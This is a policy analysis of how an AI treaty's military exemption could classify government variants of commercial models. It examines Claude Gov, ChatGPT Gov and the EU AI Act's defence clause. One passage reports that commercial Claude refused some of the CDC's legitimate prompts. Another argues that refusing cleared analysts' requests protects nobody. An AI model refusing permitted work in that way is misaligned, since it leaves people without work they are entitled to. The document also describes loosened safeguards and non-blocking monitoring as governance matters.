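# Treaty classification of government-specific variants of commercial frontier AI models

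## Why a treaty would have to classify government variants

Several AI companies sell government variants of their commercial models, which they retrain, reconfigure or host separately for governments and armed forces. No treaty in force settles how to treat these variants. If states agreed on duties for companies that develop advanced AI but exempted military systems, as the European Union did in its AI Act, someone would have to decide whether each variant was exempt.

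Suppose a company trains a large model and sells it to the public as a chatbot and programming assistant. It then trains the same model further on material from an intelligence agency, so that the new version handles secret documents that the public version declines to discuss, and installs it on the agency's classified network. The agency's model could count as a separate military system or as another product of a civilian development programme. This is close to existing practice. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) presented custom models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information", and OpenAI offers agencies a version of its chatbot called ChatGPT Gov.

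Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that the Pentagon was using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in the US-Israeli war against Iran. "Claude" in that report could mean the commercial model or a government variant. Under a treaty with a military exemption, the rules that had applied to the model's training could depend on which one it was.

### Models, training and safeguards

A frontier AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The company sets these weights in stages. In pre-training, the large first run, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and a program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. Most of the model's general abilities, including its command of languages, programming and science, come from this stage. Fine-tuning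 is further training that changes some or all of an existing model's weights. The company may train the model on examples of the answers it wants, or use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

The base model is the commercial general-purpose model from which a company makes a variant. For classification, the relevant starting point is that model as the company sells it, including its fine-tuning, although engineers often use "base model" to mean a model that has only been pre-trained.

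Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) of training data. By that rule, pre-training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 1 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one ten-thousandth as much. These figures are illustrative, but gaps this large are possible, and a small amount of fine-tuning can still change a model's behaviour considerably.

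Safeguards limit what a model will do for a user. Some are in the weights. Refusal training, a form of fine-tuning, makes a model decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Other safeguards are outside the weights, including filters, classifiers (programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs) and the usage rules in a customer's contract.

The difference between a model and a system therefore matters. The model is the trained weights, and the system is the model plus its interface, tools, filters and hosting. A company can make a government variant by switching off a filter, which produces a new system around the same model, or by fine-tuning, which produces a new model as well. An analyst at the agency may not notice which change was made, since either can lead the variant to answer requests that the public product refuses.

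### What turns on the classification

A military exemption excludes military, defence or national security AI from a treaty or law. Its effect depends on whether it removes development duties, use duties or both. Development duties apply to training and testing. For example, a treaty might require companies to report any training run above a set number of FLOP, to test the finished model for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, and to admit inspectors who check both. Use duties govern who may have access to a deployed model, for which tasks, and under what human supervision.

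If the agency's variant counts as a separate system and is exempt from both sets of duties, the company can retrain it without reporting the work, and the company and the agency can decide between themselves whether to test it. How much this weakens the treaty depends on what the company changed. Much of what inspectors learned about the base model's abilities would still apply to the variant, but their results would be a poor guide to a version with fewer safeguards or one trained in a new skill. A company that wanted to hide a large training run could also carry it out under a defence contract and later bring the data, the methods or even the weights back into its commercial products.

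The argument for exempting the variant is still serious. Its users are few and vetted, the network is closed, and refusing to summarise a secret document for an analyst cleared to read it protects nobody. Anthropic says its government models underwent the same safety testing as its other models. If that is generally true of such products, an exemption would do little harm in practice. But this is the company's own account, and treaty inspectors would have no right to check it under a full exemption.

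If the variant is treated as part of the same development as the commercial model, the treaty's duties still apply inside the agency, and inspectors can claim access to a defence product. The training data may contain classified documents, and the test records would reveal which tasks the agency cares about and how well the model performs them. Some inspectors might be nationals of a rival state. Governments could respond by refusing access, staying out of the treaty, or commissioning models from secret programmes that involve no commercial company. That last response would leave inspectors knowing less than they did before.

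The exemption would do the most damage if it spread to the base model. The variant gets nearly all of its general ability from pre-training, so a government could argue that the pre-training run was a stage in building a defence system. This argument would be easier to make if a defence ministry had helped pay for the run or had signed its contract before the run began. If the argument succeeded, the civilian model would also be exempt, even though the public uses it every day and nothing about it is secret. With the figures above, 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP of defence work would exempt 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of civilian training. Any company with a single government customer could then claim the exemption, and the companies that build the most capable models are the most likely to have such a customer.

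Whatever label the treaty gives a variant, timing is a problem, because development duties begin with pre-training, perhaps a year or more before the company makes the variant or knows who will buy it. If the variant is classified only on delivery to the agency, most of those duties will already have fallen due, and the drafters would have to decide whether the classification cancels them retroactively.

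### Where international talks stand

As of late November 2026, states were discussing military AI in several forums, but none of these forums had produced a classification of model variants. Most of the discussion concerned how armed forces use AI. A rule about use does not need to classify variants, because it applies to a weapon or a decision regardless of where the underlying model came from.

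The text with the widest scope, a declaration of 20 principles from the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in Spain, is not binding. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, according to a Reuters report carried by Asia Financial. The United States and China did not. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training for personnel. Around 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed a more modest text at the earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. Several delegates attributed the hesitation in Spain to tensions between Washington and its European allies. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some countries were also uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. The 35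 signatories agreed to share information on their national oversight only "where consistent with national security".

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols restrict particular arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 called on the convention's members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. On 21 November 2026, a review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in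 the mandate, and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Nearly 100 states had pressed for a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A treaty on AI development with the same voting rule would presumably let the main producers of military AI veto the scope of its exemption.

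The ambassador who presented the final report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group had adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed text as a definition of the weapons. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises such a weapon as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that can find, choose and attack a target with no operator intervening in those tasks. A model that translates intercepted messages for an analyst falls outside that description, but the same weights would be a component of an autonomous weapon if they were built into a drone that picks and strikes its own targets. The definition covers the whole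 weapon and does not settle whether the company that trained the model was doing civilian or military work.

One clause in the draft comes close to a rule on variants. Under it, states should review any modification to an existing autonomous weapon that significantly affects its targeting functions or anticipated effects, to ensure the weapon still complies with the law of armed conflict. Fine-tuning a model inside a drone could trigger such a review. But the comparison is between earlier and later versions of the same weapon, and does not include the commercial model from which the software came. The draft also encourages states to share their legal review practices, but only voluntarily and with regard for national security and "commercial restrictions on proprietary information". A government variant raises both concerns. States that place these limits on sharing review practices would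 probably resist foreign inspection of a classified model far more strongly.

The understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping is recorded in even less text. The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". In the same interview, he also said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Both statements appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second is much narrower, since the choice of a single target is a military decision but hardly a major operation.

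VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI remains under human control, but does not mention military decisions. In a Czech report, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Volný asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to approve each strike. The report also noted that Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on the use of nuclear weapons in human hands. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On any reading, the understanding concerns how AI is used, so it would apply equally to a public chatbot, a government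 variant and a model that an army had trained for itself.

A separate US-China dialogue on AI comes closer to covering model development. The two governments agreed to it in September 2026, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Release is an awkward trigger for testing government variants, because a company can deliver a model to an agency without releasing anything to the public. The two governments can exchange testing methods without settling whether such a delivery counts as release, but a duty to test would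 have to settle it. A binding duty looks distant while the US president opposes, in words that VOA quoted, "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

A treaty that did impose development duties could use three tests to classify a variant. The lineage test classifies it by the model it descends from. The compute test classifies it by how much training compute the company added to the base model. The function test classifies it by what it does differently from the base model, or by what the company made it for and how the government uses it.

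## Finding out what was changed in the variant

All three tests start from what someone did to the base model to turn it into the variant. Product names do not show this, because companies call models "custom" or "tailored" whether they have retrained them or only moved them to another data centre. The difference matters under a treaty with development duties, because retraining a model is development on any definition, while moving a finished one is closer to delivery.

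The first step is to compile a record of changes. It would identify the exact version of the base model and list every later change, with its date, the organisation that made it, and whether it altered the weights. Anyone who holds the weights from before and after a change can check the last entry by comparing them number by number, and any difference means that the weights changed.

### Five kinds of change

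The changes fall into five kinds. The boundaries are practical rather than legal, and one variant can involve several kinds at once.

| Kind of change | What happens | Do the weights change? | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting only | The same model runs on different computers, such as an agency's own cloud | No | The cloud provider or the agency, with the developer's permission |
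| System settings and tools | The model gets new standing instructions, document search or links to other software | No | The agency, a contractor or the developer |
| Safeguards | Filters, refusals or usage rules become looser or stricter | Only if the refusal training changes | Usually the developer |
| Light fine-tuning | A short period of further training adjusts behaviour or adds knowledge of a subject | Yes | The developer, or a contractor with access to the weights |
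| Substantial further training | A long period of further training uses a large new body of data, which may be classified | Yes | The developer or the government, in a secure data centre if the data are classified |

New settings or tools can transform what a system does without changing the model. Suppose an analyst's software pastes a secret report into the model's input. The model can then answer questions about the report, but its weights stay the same. If the company trained the model on the report instead, the weights would change, and traces of the report could surface in answers to people without clearance to read it. Until March 2026, the Pentagon had let AI models read classified data but not learn from it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Tools also extend a system without changing the model's weights. Anthropic explained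 in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the Pentagon, that Claude can retrieve information, run code and carry out open-ended tasks when configured with the right tools.

Changes to safeguards are hard to identify because a model may refuse fewer requests whether or not its weights have changed. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit. The court's summary of the incident does not specify whether the fix was a new setting, a looser filter, a different contract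 term or another model.

Light fine-tuning and substantial further training both change a model's weights, and there is no accepted line between them. The obvious measure is training compute. Another is how much the weights changed, but that depends on how one counts. A model stores its weights in large tables. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, engineers freeze a table, train two much smaller ones, and add their product to the original. If the original table is 10,000 × 10,000, it holds 100 million weights, and the smaller ones might be 10,000 × 16 and 16 × 10,000. Engineers then train only 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% of 100 million, but adding the product normally changes every weight in the original table.

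A company could therefore truthfully report either that it changed the whole table or that it trained only a third of one per cent as many numbers as the table holds. To prevent such different descriptions of the same change, the record should give the training method, the number of tokens, the compute used in FLOP and the size of the overall difference between the old and new weights. It should also count the thin tables as a change to the weights even when the company keeps them in a separate file and leaves the original weights untouched, because the model's answers depend on both.

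### Commercial models in government clouds

ChatGPT Gov is the clearest case of a variant in which only the hosting changed. *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of the chatbot that agencies can run in their own Microsoft Azure cloud, which makes it easier for them to meet government security rules. The model was GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Many of the features came from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, and OpenAI's ordinary usage policies applied. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it retrained the model, although it called the product "a new tailored version of ChatGPT".

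Even here, the record would have to cover changes made after delivery. ChatGPT Gov lets employees build and share custom GPTs, which are saved versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and files. An agency's staff could make hundreds of small changes to settings this way without affecting the weights, and OpenAI might have no list of them.

When OpenAI brought its government work under one heading in June 2025, it listed "custom models for national security, offered on a limited basis" separately from ChatGPT Gov (OpenAI, 2025). This suggests that the custom models differ from the commercial ones in more than their hosting, although the company did not explain what it had customised.

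Anthropic's equivalent of ChatGPT Gov is Claude for Government, an application for agencies that need FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US programme that approves cloud services for unclassified data. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reports that Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of public sector, announced at a conference that the application offers Fable 5.1, a commercial model. Carlson also said that two other commercial lines, Mythos and Opus, would become available in classified environments. A model on a classified network may therefore be an ordinary commercial one, so its location alone is not evidence that it was retrained.

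On 30 November 2026, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud region for US government work. Approved customers can use Mythos there on material subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for defence goods and technical data, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). The arms rules here concern the customer's material. The models have their ordinary names and version numbers, which suggests that the differences lie in the hosting and customer vetting.

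Claude for Government is easy to confuse with Claude Gov, Anthropic's retrained line. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists them as separate products, with Claude Gov for classified environments. The court wrote that Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to deliver "Claude Gov" to all three branches of the US government. But Anthropic's announcement restricted Claude Gov to people working in classified environments, so the agreement may have concerned Claude for Government. If so, the model's name is wrong even in a careful court record, and a treaty that classified variants by name would repeat such errors.

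ChatGPT Mil is harder to classify. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was adding ChatGPT Mil and a version of SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok to its internal platform, GenAI.mil. The platform already offered a military version of Google's Gemini and had 1.7 million users. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that both new products are for sensitive but unclassified information. Much of the work is routine, such as personnel, logistics and contracting.

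It is unclear whether the weights of either product differ from those of the commercial models. The Pentagon promised "a familiar commercial experience", which suggests changes to hosting and settings, but also a product "tailored to warfighter needs", which would fit any of the five kinds. ChatGPT Mil will not use the department's data to train OpenAI's models, which rules out learning from daily use, but OpenAI could still have fine-tuned the model before delivering it. For Grok, the announcement described a choice of reasoning levels (auto, fast and expert), which a company can normally offer without retraining the model.

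### Two names for one model

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos appear to present the opposite problem, one model with two product names. They are usually described as the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's product menu groups them as "Mythos (including Fable)", though a website menu is weak evidence about weights. If the safeguards differ only in filters and access rules, Fable and Mythos share every weight. If Anthropic also gave Fable extra refusal training, they are closely related models with different weights, and the record would need an entry for each.

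The distinction matters because a government might classify Mythos as a military system after installing it on a secret network. If the weights are identical, the treaty would then exempt the file under one name and cover it under the other.

When US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to these models in June 2026, they had to choose how to name them. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) identified the controlled items as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are product names with version numbers. Listing both made sense if the two models share weights, because an order covering only Mythos would have left the same weights available abroad behind Fable's safeguards.

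Product names are quick to write into an order, and officials in a hurry may have no better option, but names go out of date. The controls were brief, as FedScoop noted, and Anthropic has since offered Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. If a list names only version 5, people could dispute whether it covers version 5.1, a version fine-tuned for an allied army, or the original weights under a new name. A treaty meant to last for years would need to identify the weights and treat the product name as a label.

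### Claude Gov

Claude Gov is the best-documented case of a company changing a model's weights for government customers. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025, three months before Anthropic announced it publicly, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A classification system that relied on public announcements would have missed it for those three months. A person familiar with the product said it could run in top-secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*.

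The announcement called the models custom without explaining how Anthropic had customised them. In its complaint, Anthropic referred to "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks", which presumably means Claude Gov. If so, the fine-tuning would make Claude Gov a new model as well as a new system.

The amount of fine-tuning is much less clear. Anthropic claimed several improvements besides fewer refusals, including a better grasp of defence and intelligence documents, of certain languages and dialects, and of complex cybersecurity data. Removing a filter cannot improve a model's grasp of a dialect, so if the gains are real, Anthropic either trained the model on relevant material or started from a better model than the one agencies had before. Nextgov/FCW noted that agencies could already use two older models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's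 cloud. If "enhanced" means better than those, some of the improvement may have come from ordinary progress in Anthropic's commercial models. Only a comparison of Claude Gov with its own base model would separate the two causes.

Anthropic appears to have made the weight changes itself, using feedback from agencies. AIChief's *Pentagon & Anthropic Nearly Aligned, Court Filing Reveals* reports a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, then Anthropic's head of public sector, that to his knowledge no other AI company had used security-cleared staff to develop models for classified environments. His claim is about who did the work and does not establish that the training data were classified.

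The court record is most useful on safeguards. The court explained that commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training that makes the model follow human intentions more reliably, monitoring that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Anthropic seems to have loosened all three for Claude Gov.

The variant is trained to refuse less often when asked to work on classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. Its monitoring gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. As of January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two prohibitions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could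 not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

An entry that read only "safeguards reduced" would not show whether the change was to the weights, the software around them or a contract. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned their contract. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, and granting it would not in itself have changed the model's weights.

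Another finding, that deployed Claude models are static, makes the record easier to keep. The models do not drift or learn while in use, and Anthropic cannot alter them or shut them down from outside. To change a model, Anthropic must train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving it for operations. Each installed version could therefore have its own entry, written while the government is already testing the model. These facts rest on sworn statements from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it could not interfere with military systems, but the government did not dispute them.

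However, Anthropic could not write the whole record, because its part in a Pentagon deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or a main contractor. It cannot see the prompts that users enter, and others decide which instructions, databases and tools to add. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of infrastructure companies does much of the work that lets agencies use commercial models on secret data. Thousands of Pentagon teams use the platform of one such company, Ask Sage. The developer would have to account for the weights, and the contractor or agency for the system built around them.

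### Training on military data

Claude Gov shows that a company can retrain a model for secret work without necessarily using secret data. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to go further and have AI companies train military versions of their models on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, according to a US defence official cited by MIT Technology Review. As The Decoder summarised the plan, a copy of a model would be trained on the classified data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon intended to test how well models performed with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

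The accounts differ on who would do the training. The Decoder described companies training their own models, while Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* described the Pentagon training copies of them. If the government ran the training, the developer might know that its model had changed without knowing what the model had learned or how much compute the training took. Inspectors would then learn little from questioning the company, even if it answered honestly.

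The plan could also produce more variants. Engadget reported that Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the whole department could give people information above their clearance. The Pentagon could address this by training a separate version for each clearance level or type of mission. It might then hold a dozen models with different weights, all derived from one commercial release.

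When Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, it already expected to build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD [Department of Defense] data". Much defence data is unclassified, so this need not have involved secrets. In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic described work under the contract to find uses for Claude, with a prototype to follow eventually.

The March reports describe a plan, and the products that reached GenAI.mil later in the year do not show that the Pentagon carried it out. Those products are for unclassified work, and a model can be useful for that without having trained on secret documents. Even if the plan went ahead, the secrecy of the data would not determine how much compute the training used. A long run on a large body of intelligence reports would be substantial further training, while a short run on a few thousand documents would be light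 fine-tuning.

### What remains unknown about each product

The companies' public descriptions of these products give no figures for the training compute added to the base model or for the size of the weight changes. Other gaps vary by product:

- ChatGPT Gov: which exact version of GPT-4o agencies received, which models have replaced it, and whether any agency has changed the filters. The added compute was probably zero, but OpenAI's description implies this without stating it.
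- OpenAI's custom national security models: which base models they came from, what OpenAI changed, how long it trained them and who uses them.
- ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government: whether the weights differ from the commercial models at all. If they do, the base model, the training data and the compute are also unknown.
- Claude for Government: whether its standing instructions and filters match those of the commercial product, given that the model inside is a commercial one.
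- Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: whether the two share every weight or differ in their refusal training, and how much compute any such training took.
- Claude Gov: which commercial model each version came from, how many versions there have been, how many tokens and FLOP the fine-tuning used, how far the weights moved, and whether the training data included classified documents.
- Models trained on classified data: whether any exist yet, and if so who ran the training, on how much data and with how much compute.

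## Deciding what the exemption attaches to

A record of changes shows how the weights were changed, but whether the result is exempt depends on what the treaty's military exemption attaches to. Before anyone applies a test, the drafters have to decide whether the exemption attaches to a development project, a model, a deployed system or a use. A project is a programme of work with a purpose and a budget, such as a contract to build an analysis tool for an intelligence agency. A use is a type of task, such as translating intercepted messages.

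Suppose a company pre-trains a base model, sells it to the public, and fine-tunes a copy that an intelligence agency installs on its classified network. A year later, the agency gives a civilian flood-relief office its own installation of the variant. The same four steps get different answers:

| Exemption attaches to | Pre-training the base model | Fine-tuning the variant | Intelligence work | Flood relief |
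|---|---|---|---|---|
| A military project | Exempt if the project includes the run | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear |
| A military model | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| A military system | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| A military use | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered |

If the exemption attaches to projects, the main dispute will be about when the project began, since that decides whether the exemption also covers the base model.

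An exemption for models attaches to the weights, so the variant would stay exempt even if the flood-relief office used it. The treaty would also have to exempt both government and public use or neither when the company changed only the hosting, as OpenAI appears to have done with ChatGPT Gov, because the agency and the public then use the same weights.

Attaching the exemption to systems handles that case easily, because the agency's installation is a separate system even when the model inside is identical. An exemption for uses is the narrowest in principle, but applying it requires knowing what the agency does with the variant, which intelligence agencies guard closely.

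### The military clause in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act attaches its exemption to the purpose of an AI system. Article 2(3) excludes a system from the Act, "with or without modification", "where and in so far" its marketing, entry into service or use is "exclusively" for defence, military or national security purposes. The exemption applies regardless of the type of organisation, so a private contractor can rely on it as well as a ministry.

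An earlier draft would have excluded systems developed exclusively for military purposes. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) objected that a compromise text left unclear the status of systems that a private company built without a government order to sell only to armed forces. The adopted clause attaches to marketing and use instead of development, so a system's origin matters much less. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other paragraphs of Article 2 in July 2026 but left the military clause unchanged.

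The words "with or without modification" mean an army running the public model unchanged can claim the exemption for that use, just as an army that commissioned months of retraining can. EU regulators would not need a record of changes to the model to apply the clause.

"In so far" and "exclusively" are compatible if the exclusivity requirement applies separately to each act of marketing a system, putting it into service or using it. Otherwise they seem to conflict, because "in so far" suggests that the exemption can cover part of what happens to a system, while "exclusively" suggests that it must cover all or none. Recital 24, part of the explanatory introduction that helps courts interpret the articles, supports applying the requirement to each act separately. A supplier that markets one system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but the Act does not apply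 to an army's use of that system for military purposes.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are non-binding and date from February 2025, give the example of a company that offers a biometric identification system for both law enforcement and national security. The company has to make the system comply with the Act, but an intelligence agency's use of it to gather intelligence is exempt.

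By the same reasoning, a commercial chatbot stays covered even if many armies buy it. A variant that a company supplies only to intelligence agencies for intelligence work would be exempt. A government edition sold to courts, parliaments and health ministries would be covered, even if the defence ministry also bought it.

The difficult cases are inside the defence ministry. According to the Commission, the exclusion depends on a system's purpose or use, not on who operates it. Much of the work on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform, is routine administration. If a European ministry bought a similar product, the supplier could argue that paying soldiers serves national defence, and a regulator could reply that payroll software does the same job in any ministry. The Act does not define "military" or "defence", but the EU's Court of Justice has defined national security, which includes preventing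 terrorism but not, for example, road safety.

The supplier also has some control over whether the exemption applies. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the supplier specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A supplier could therefore write "for defence use only" in all three, but this would not protect a customer who used the system for something else.

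The exemption can also apply to a variant hosted outside the Union. Article 2(3) excludes a variant that runs in an American data centre and sends its analyses to an army in Europe, as long as the company has not marketed it or put it into service in the Union and the army uses the output only for the listed purposes.

### Whether the clause covers the model

Article 2(3), the military exemption, refers to AI systems but not to AI models. This matters because the Act imposes separate duties on companies that market general-purpose models. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg et al., 2024) explains that these companies must document how they trained and tested a model and publish a summary of the training content. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, they must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model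 against theft and attack. If the military exemption covers only systems, these duties still apply when an army becomes a customer.

The neighbouring paragraphs favour that reading. Article 2(6), on scientific research, and Article 2(8), on work before a product reaches the market, both refer to "AI systems or AI models". The drafters knew how to include models but did not do so in the military clause. They also treated systems and models differently for open-source software. Article 2(12) exempts many open-source systems from the Act, while open-source general-purpose models have a separate, narrower exemption that covers some documentation duties and does not apply if they pose systemic risk.

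Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act begins with a rule that is broader than its exemption for AI systems. The Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and must not "in any event" affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of organisation they entrust with the work. Because this rule is not limited to systems, a government that commissioned a model for its intelligence service could rely on it without invoking the exemption for systems.

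Exempting the system would also be of little practical use if the duties on the model inside it still required disclosing secrets. For example, a company that had fine-tuned a model on secret reports could hardly publish a detailed summary of its training content.

The legislators could also have left out "models" by accident. Hermanns and colleagues note that they added general-purpose AI to the Act after large language models took off in late 2022, and never defined "AI model". But they wrote "models" into the two neighbouring paragraphs, so an oversight is not the most likely explanation.

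There is a strong case that the Act covers the base model. The company markets the model to everyone, and the Act's wording, its structure and the risk to the public all support coverage. Coverage of the variant's own weights is more doubtful, and a government would probably succeed in arguing that they are exempt if it had commissioned them for secret intelligence work. The variant might still count as a continuation of the base model under the Commission's rule on a model's life cycle, which bears on the lineage test, but only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

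The Act places few duties on the developer of even a covered model while the model is still in training. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company markets a model or puts a system into service, which the Commission describes as the "market-based logic" of the Act. A ministry that trained a model itself and never supplied it to anyone might therefore have no duties for that model, even without a military exemption. A treaty that required companies to report large training runs in advance could not use this approach, because the duty would begin only after the run had ended.

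### Systems that move between military and civilian use

Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, a system that an agency acquired for a military purpose falls within the Act if it is then used, "temporarily or permanently", for a civilian, humanitarian or law enforcement purpose, such as flood relief. The organisation that puts the system to the new use must make sure that it complies, unless it already does. The Commission's guidance adds that compliance must be verified before the new use begins.

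When an army uses a civilian system for military purposes, that use falls outside the Act, but the supplier's duties for the civilian product continue.

This rule stops a system from keeping its military label in civilian use, but it makes the organisation least able to ensure compliance responsible for it. The flood-relief office did not train the variant and may not have clearance to see the training data. *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) reported a related objection from Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi. He argued that by the time a system enters the civilian market, regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data, trained the model or built their assumptions into it. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that military AI is still governed by defence procurement and certification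 standards, which are in effect mandatory. Frank Slijper of the peace organisation PAX doubted that these standards were enough for systems that keep changing.

Gambula is probably right that armies test what they buy, but a procurement test measures whether a system does the job the army wants. A variant could pass while refusing too few requests for civilian use. A treaty could partly address this by requiring the developer to keep training and test records from the start, sealed for as long as the exemption applied. If the variant moved to civilian use, a regulator could open the records instead of trying to reconstruct them.

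Recital 24 also does not cover a company that reuses the variant's training methods or data in its next commercial model. No system would have moved out of exempt use, so the earlier work would stay outside the rules.

### National security, national defence and the non-military domain

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, chose differently in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024. Article 3 has separate rules for national security and national defence.

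The convention lets each state choose whether to apply it to activities in the life cycle of an AI system that relate to protecting the state's national security interests. A state may exempt these activities on the understanding that it conducts them in line with international law, including human rights law, and respects its democratic institutions. Matters relating to national defence are outside the convention altogether, without that condition.

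An intelligence agency's variant could therefore fall under the first rule and an army's variant under the second, even if the company delivered the same weights to both. A military intelligence service's variant would be hard to place under either rule. The difference has some practical effect, because a citizen or another state could hold a government to the conditions on national security, but the convention contains nothing they could invoke on defence.

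The phrase "activities within the lifecycle" also covers earlier stages than the EU's language of marketing and use, since it includes training a variant. But the convention excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most fine-tuning before delivery would fall within that exclusion.

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou traces the convention's national security clause to the same political will that produced the EU exemption. She finds the clause hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. States that belong to both conventions would still be liable for human rights violations committed with an exempt AI system. An exemption from one treaty does not cancel duties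 under another, and a treaty on AI development could say so expressly.

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and limited the subject matter of both to the non-military domain. The panel assesses research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and the dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss policy. Neither can order a company to do anything, so an imprecise boundary does little harm. For example, the panel can review studies of a commercial model's abilities in biology or computer security without deciding whether military customers have bought the same model.

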